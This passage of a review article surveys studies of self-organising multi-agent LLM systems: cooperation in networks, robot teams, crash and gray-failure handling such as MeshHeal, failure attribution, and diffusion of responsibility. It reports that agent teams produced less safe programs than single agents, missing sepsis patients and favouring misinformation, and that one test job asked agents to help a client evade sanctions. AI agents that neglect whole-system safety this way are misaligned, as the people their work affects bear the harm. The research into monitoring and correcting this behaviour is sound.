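The table shows the results for the mixed groups. The link counts are calculated from the reported averages per agent. Eight agents can have at most 28 links.

| Starting network | Links at the start | Links at the end | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 25 | 26 | 66% |
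| Preferential attachment | 14 | 23 | 70% |
| Random | 10 | 20 | 76% |

Fardnia and colleagues do not report who dropped whom, but in total agents added more links than they dropped, even though Phi-3 cooperated only 28–37% of the time and Mistral at least 94%. The agents evidently did not cut off enough defectors to thin the network. In groups running a single model, by contrast, link counts did vary with behaviour. Cooperative groups, such as those running Mistral, tended to gain links, while groups with little cooperation, such as those running Gemma 3, lost them.

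Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure for the higher cooperation. But the random network also started with the fewest links, and cooperating costs more with more neighbours. An agent with 2.5 neighbours, the average in the random network, pays about $0.13 per round to cooperate, while one with 6.25, the average in the small-world network, pays $0.31. An agent that can't afford this has to defect. Cooperation rises as the starting number of links falls, so cost may explain the whole difference. The study had no group with fixed links, so the effect of rewiring itself is unknown.

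The wording of the prompt mattered more than the starting network. Cooperation averaged 65% with neutral instructions, 89% with instructions to maximise one's own wealth, and 93% with instructions to maximise everyone's. The models were small and answered in one word, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current agents would cooperate. The results do show that agents don't necessarily exclude free riders even when they can drop partners.

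### Robots that call for help but rarely let go

In *Tool-RoCo*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how agents build a team during a task. Two or three simulated robots had to pack groceries, sort cubes or put a cup and a mug on the right coasters. In the self-organised version, each robot has its own language model and sees only its surroundings. One robot starts alone, and robots call in or release others with tool calls, just as they do to pick up objects. In a centralised version, one model sees everything and decides which robots to activate or release. Two further versions keep all robots active throughout.

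Across the two versions with these tools, only 7.09% of tool calls concerned other robots. Of those, 96.42% called a robot in and the rest released one. The table averages the three tasks with equal weight. Its averages for releases leave out tasks with no calls about other robots.

| Model | Share of calls about other robots, centralised | Share of calls about other robots, self-organised | Share of those that were releases, centralised | Share of those that were releases, self-organised |
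|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 0.6% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 7.0% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 14.3% | 31% | 0% |

No self-organised robot released a partner. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models prefer to work alone and cannot tell when they no longer need help. The first conclusion is doubtful because a robot needs to call each partner only once. If the first robot calls in both others and the three then make 30 ordinary tool calls, only 2 of the 32 calls (6%) concern other robots, although the team is complete. The tasks also give little reason to release anyone, since they were built for two or three robots. A better test would include more robots than the task needs and count the tokens that idle robots use.

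Success rates show a clearer difference between the designs. With four models and three tasks, each design had 12 chances to succeed.

| Design | Robots can be called in or released | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | No | 10 |
| Centralised | Yes | 7 |
| Decentralised | No | 0 |
| Self-organised | Yes | 2 |

Besides its authority, the central model had the advantage of seeing the whole scene, while each decentralised robot saw only its own part. The smaller models often failed to write a valid tool call. GPT-5 achieved both self-organised successes, one on the cup-and-mug task, where it called for help most often (26% of its calls), and the other on the packing task, where it did so least often (6%).

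Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the two larger ones already asked for help more often than the small ones. More recent agents can also drop partners they don't need, as Agensh's workers did when they cancelled surplus requests to integrators.

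## Faults and responsibility when no agent is in charge

The robustness that advocates claim for groups without a coordinator depends on what goes wrong. Partners can notice when an agent crashes because it stops replying, but an agent may also keep replying while its work gets worse. The self-organised robots in the *Tool-RoCo* tests never released a partner, so they would have kept one that had stopped doing its job. A group can also fail when every agent does its own part correctly, because each one leaves a problem to the others.

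### When an agent crashes

*PANDA* can run a team of agents as a star, a chain or a mesh whose agents agree on a plan by voting. In its experiments, ten agents running GPT-5.4-mini answered HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia. The experiments made at least one agent crash during every task. In a separate test, no agent crashed, but one always returned an unrelated search result.

| System | Design | Correct, no fault | Tasks finished despite crashes | Correct, one faulty agent |
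|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Central coordinator | 42.5 | 0 | 45.0 |
| Internet of Agents | Tree of coordinators | 72.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| AgentNet | No coordinator | 67.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PANDA, star | Central coordinator | 66.5 | 100 | 64.0 |
| PANDA, chain | No coordinator | 64.5 | 100 | 58.5 |
| PANDA, mesh | No coordinator | 70.0 | 100 | 69.5 |

Whether tasks survived a crash depended on having a procedure for replacing the missing agent, not on having a coordinator. PANDA's star topology finished every task and AgentNet finished none. Each PANDA agent regularly pings another, and if it gets no reply, it asks several others to try. If they fail too, the group removes the silent agent, and another agent with the same skills takes over its unfinished subtask. In a large group, each agent has about a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of receiving a ping in any period, so the group detects a crash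 after 1.6 periods on average, however large it is.

In PANDA's star topology, the agent that first received the task can watch the coordinator, and a peer can keep a copy of the plan. PANDA's results don't separate coordinator crashes from worker crashes, so they don't show how well this backup works. Dochkina's removal tests don't show it either, because they covered neither a failed coordinator nor the loss of a real hub.

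### When an agent keeps working but gets worse

The last column of the table is less favourable to decentralised designs. AgentNet fell from 67.5% to 1.0% with one faulty agent, probably because an AgentNet agent can execute a whole task without another agent seeing the answer. Magentic-One lost nothing, although it could not replace the faulty agent. Its other agents could search the same pages. When each agent could search only half of Wikipedia, Magentic-One fell from 25.5% to 6.5%.

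An older experiment also favours hierarchy. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a judge or critic sees several agents' answers, by 10.5% in flat systems and by 23.7% in linear ones. But the faulty agent never gave the final answer, so the experiment did not test a faulty judge. One of the two flat systems also had only two agents, so the faulty agent was half the team. Kim and colleagues' error-amplification factors also favour hierarchy, but they measure the text of the logs, not failed tasks.

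Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, did test a faulty coordinator. They study gray failures, in which an agent still replies and follows the protocol but its work has become persistently worse, for example because its memory is out of date or its model has changed. Their system has no coordinator, and handles such an agent as follows:

1. An agent does the part of a task that matches its abilities, and passes the rest towards the nearest agent with a missing ability.
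2. Before the output goes any further, a neighbour with the same ability scores it three times, from 0 to 1.
3. If the median score is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the output, read each other's reasons and score it again. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, they write a replacement.
4. MeshHeal compares the agent's scores with its neighbours' scores on the same kind of work. An agent that falls short becomes "watched", so two reviewers check everything it produces. If it falls further short, it becomes "isolated" and gets no more work, though it still relays messages.
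5. Ten tasks later, the next suitable piece of work goes to the isolated agent as a trial. Good results make it watched again, and then normal.

For step 4, MeshHeal computes

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Here x is the agent's average shortfall against its neighbours over its last eight outputs of one kind. The median and the 25th percentile of the normal neighbours' own shortfalls are m and p. An agent becomes watched at z ≥ 1.2, and isolated when z ≥ 2 twice in a row. Suppose that healthy agents score 0.9 and a degraded one scores 0.1, close to the averages of 0.89 and 0.08 that Chen and colleagues measured. If the neighbours' shortfalls are all about zero, the eight outputs give:

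| Bad outputs among the last eight | Average shortfall x | z | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | Normal |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | Watched |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.0 | Isolated |

One bad answer is therefore not enough to stop an agent from getting work. The replacement in step 3 protects the current task while the evidence builds up.

Chen and colleagues tested six agents. Each ability was shared by three agents, and no agent could do a whole task alone. They degraded an agent by replacing its 120-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one. The table shows percentage accuracy on 126 MATH problems per phase. AutoGen's manager was agent A3.

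| System | All healthy | A5 degraded | A3 and A5 degraded | Only A3 degraded | All restored | Tokens per task after the first fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.3 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 49,000 |
| Symphony (three parallel plans and a vote) | 81.0 | 78.6 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 105,000 |
| SAC (three teams, fixed rounds of filtering) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 86.0 | 124,000 |
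| AgentNet | 79.4 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 39,000 |
| AutoGen (central manager) | 62.7 | 65.9 | 18.3 | 13.5 | 77.0 | 15,000 |

The central design's performance did not drop when a worker degraded, but it collapsed when the manager did. In a longer test over three benchmarks, with A3 and A5 both degraded, AutoGen scored 42.4%, against 83.9% for MeshHeal and 80.7% for Symphony. However, Chen and colleagues chose to degrade the manager. If two of six agents degraded at random, the manager would be one of them only a third of the time.

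AgentNet lost 21.5 points when a single agent degraded, and it was still at 56.3% after both degraded agents had recovered. Chen and colleagues argue that routing which learns only from past results gets no new evidence about an agent it avoids, so it cannot detect that the agent has recovered. MeshHeal's trial tasks supply that evidence. In all five runs, MeshHeal isolated degraded agents, after 8 to 12 tasks on average, and kept them out until they recovered. It took longer to readmit them, about 45 tasks after recovery.

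MeshHeal also isolated every degraded agent in networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents, where a third of the agents were degraded. In the largest sparse network, where each agent had about five neighbours, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 80.8% when every agent was linked to every other. But Chen and colleagues kept the links fixed and built the networks so that every agent had a healthy neighbour able to review its work. A network that agents wired themselves might not meet this condition. Comparing agents with their peers also can't detect a mistake they all make, because no agent then does worse than the others.

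### Tracing a failure back to its cause

MeshHeal tracks which agent produced each output, but in most systems someone has to work out from the logs what went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* tested whether knowing the topology makes this easier. A language model read logs of multi-agent runs and marked which of 14 types of failure had occurred, with or without being given the topology's name, how often each failure occurs under it, and a short description of its typical problems. In chains, for example, information tends to get lost between stages, while on shared boards agents reinterpret earlier instructions.

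The measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed failures and false alarms, and counts every failure type equally. On 851 logs, the extra information raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350, but raised the larger GPT-5.4's only from 0.372 to 0.399. The small model still scored 0.346 when a program inferred the topology from the log.

Some of this gain may come from recognising the software, because in the 851 logs every chain came from ChatDev, every star from Magentic and every shared board from MetaGPT. On a second set of logs, which came from other software and contained deliberately inserted faults, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and GPT-5.4 from 0.320 to 0.356.

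Knowing the type of failure does not identify the agent that caused it, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* did not test whether that agent could be found. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the problem of finding the agent and the step that first made a run go wrong. Its method builds a new graph from the log of each failed run, so the topology does not have to stay the same between runs.

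The cheaper diagnosis depends on a fixed topology. For 1,000 logs, the small model would cost about 6% as much as GPT-5.4, but only if the program infers the topology once and reuses it. If agents choose new partners in every run, the program would have to infer the topology each time, and if they change partners during a run, no single label fits the whole log. The topology didn't change during a run in any of the tests. The program was also least accurate on the designs closest to self-organisation. When all the logs came from the same software, it recognised 89% of stars and 87% of chains, but 73% of decentralised groups and 57% of shared boards.

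### Problems that belong to nobody

In one of the logs, the group failed although no agent crashed. A reviewer asked for a file-transfer program to handle interrupted transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Every agent could read the original request, but none made sure the group had met it.

People are less likely to act on a problem when others could act as well, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of language models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then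 investigated why, using five Claude models.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both on the test set. It had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program treats, so it measures how cautious a compromise the agents chose. A program that treats everyone gets a perfect score.

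The other programming task was a news recommender that picks 50 articles. Its safety score is the share of those articles that are not misinformation, but the agents also had to maximise views, and the misleading articles attract the most views.

The single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts for eight programmers, who had no links to each other. The table shows how many points lower the team scored on safety than the single agent.

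| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured diffusion of responsibility by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Agents in teams did all three less often. Each programmer could check its own part and stop, even if the assembled program sent most sepsis patients home.

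The sepsis gap averaged 24.1 points over all five models. Controlling for the three behaviours in a regression reduced it to 3.9 points, so they account for 84% of the gap. On the recommender they accounted for 16%, or 2 of 12.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The 84% is also a correlation, since the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them. Sonnet had each program's final score before it read the logs, which may have biased its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

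### What restored the single agent's caution

The next table shows how many safety points each change added to the original team, averaged over the five models. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and was allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
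|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Only the combination helped reliably. It took the sepsis team past the single agent and closed about two-thirds of the recommender gap. The lead alone was enough on sepsis but did almost nothing for the recommender. The group chat's effect on sepsis ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6. The lead made agents more likely to test and repair the complete program. The document did not, and it probably worked by making each programmer more cautious.

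Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap, whether it came from separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager. Neither did prompts that told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Peer review was easier in MeshHeal because reviewers could compare each output with the question. In the sepsis program, every part can pass its review even though the whole program misses patients.

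Srinivasan and colleagues also tested agents on ten consulting jobs, from waste management at a car plant to helping a client get around sanctions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on eight ethical criteria. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly below a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, a flat team of eleven scored 0.81 points below the single agent, and a hierarchy of twelve scored 0.95 points below. The gaps were smaller with the other models. The researchers did not measure diffusion of responsibility on these jobs.

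### A safety lead is not a hub

The programming team that neglected safety communicated entirely through a coordinator, so centralising communication did not ensure that an agent took responsibility for safety. The safety lead held that responsibility alone, without any change to the communication links. It did not hand out work or collect reports, and it could test the complete program in the team's shared files. A coordinator has more to read as the team grows, but the safety lead need not, because the length of a test report depends mostly on the program.

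It also mattered which agent was responsible. On sepsis, neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible nor making programmers report problems to the manager reliably closed the gap. The manager could read the files but not edit them, which may be why it was less effective than a lead that could edit them. A lack of authority may also explain why naming a leader had so little effect in Anthropic's game experiment and in Destefanis and Aste's coding runs.

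No study has directly tested whether a group needs central responsibility but not central communication. Such a test would need four versions of the same team on equal budgets, with or without a lead and with messages passing either through a hub or between peers. Srinivasan and colleagues came closest, but they added their safety lead only to a team with a manager. Their comparison of flat and hierarchical consulting teams used teams without a lead.

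MeshHeal suggests that a group can assign responsibility without a central agent, because its protocol gives every output a reviewer. However, no reviewer has to check that the outputs work together. A lead in a self-organising group could check this, but it would be a single point of failure for safety. If it crashed, the other agents would carry on and could deliver a program that no agent had checked as a whole.
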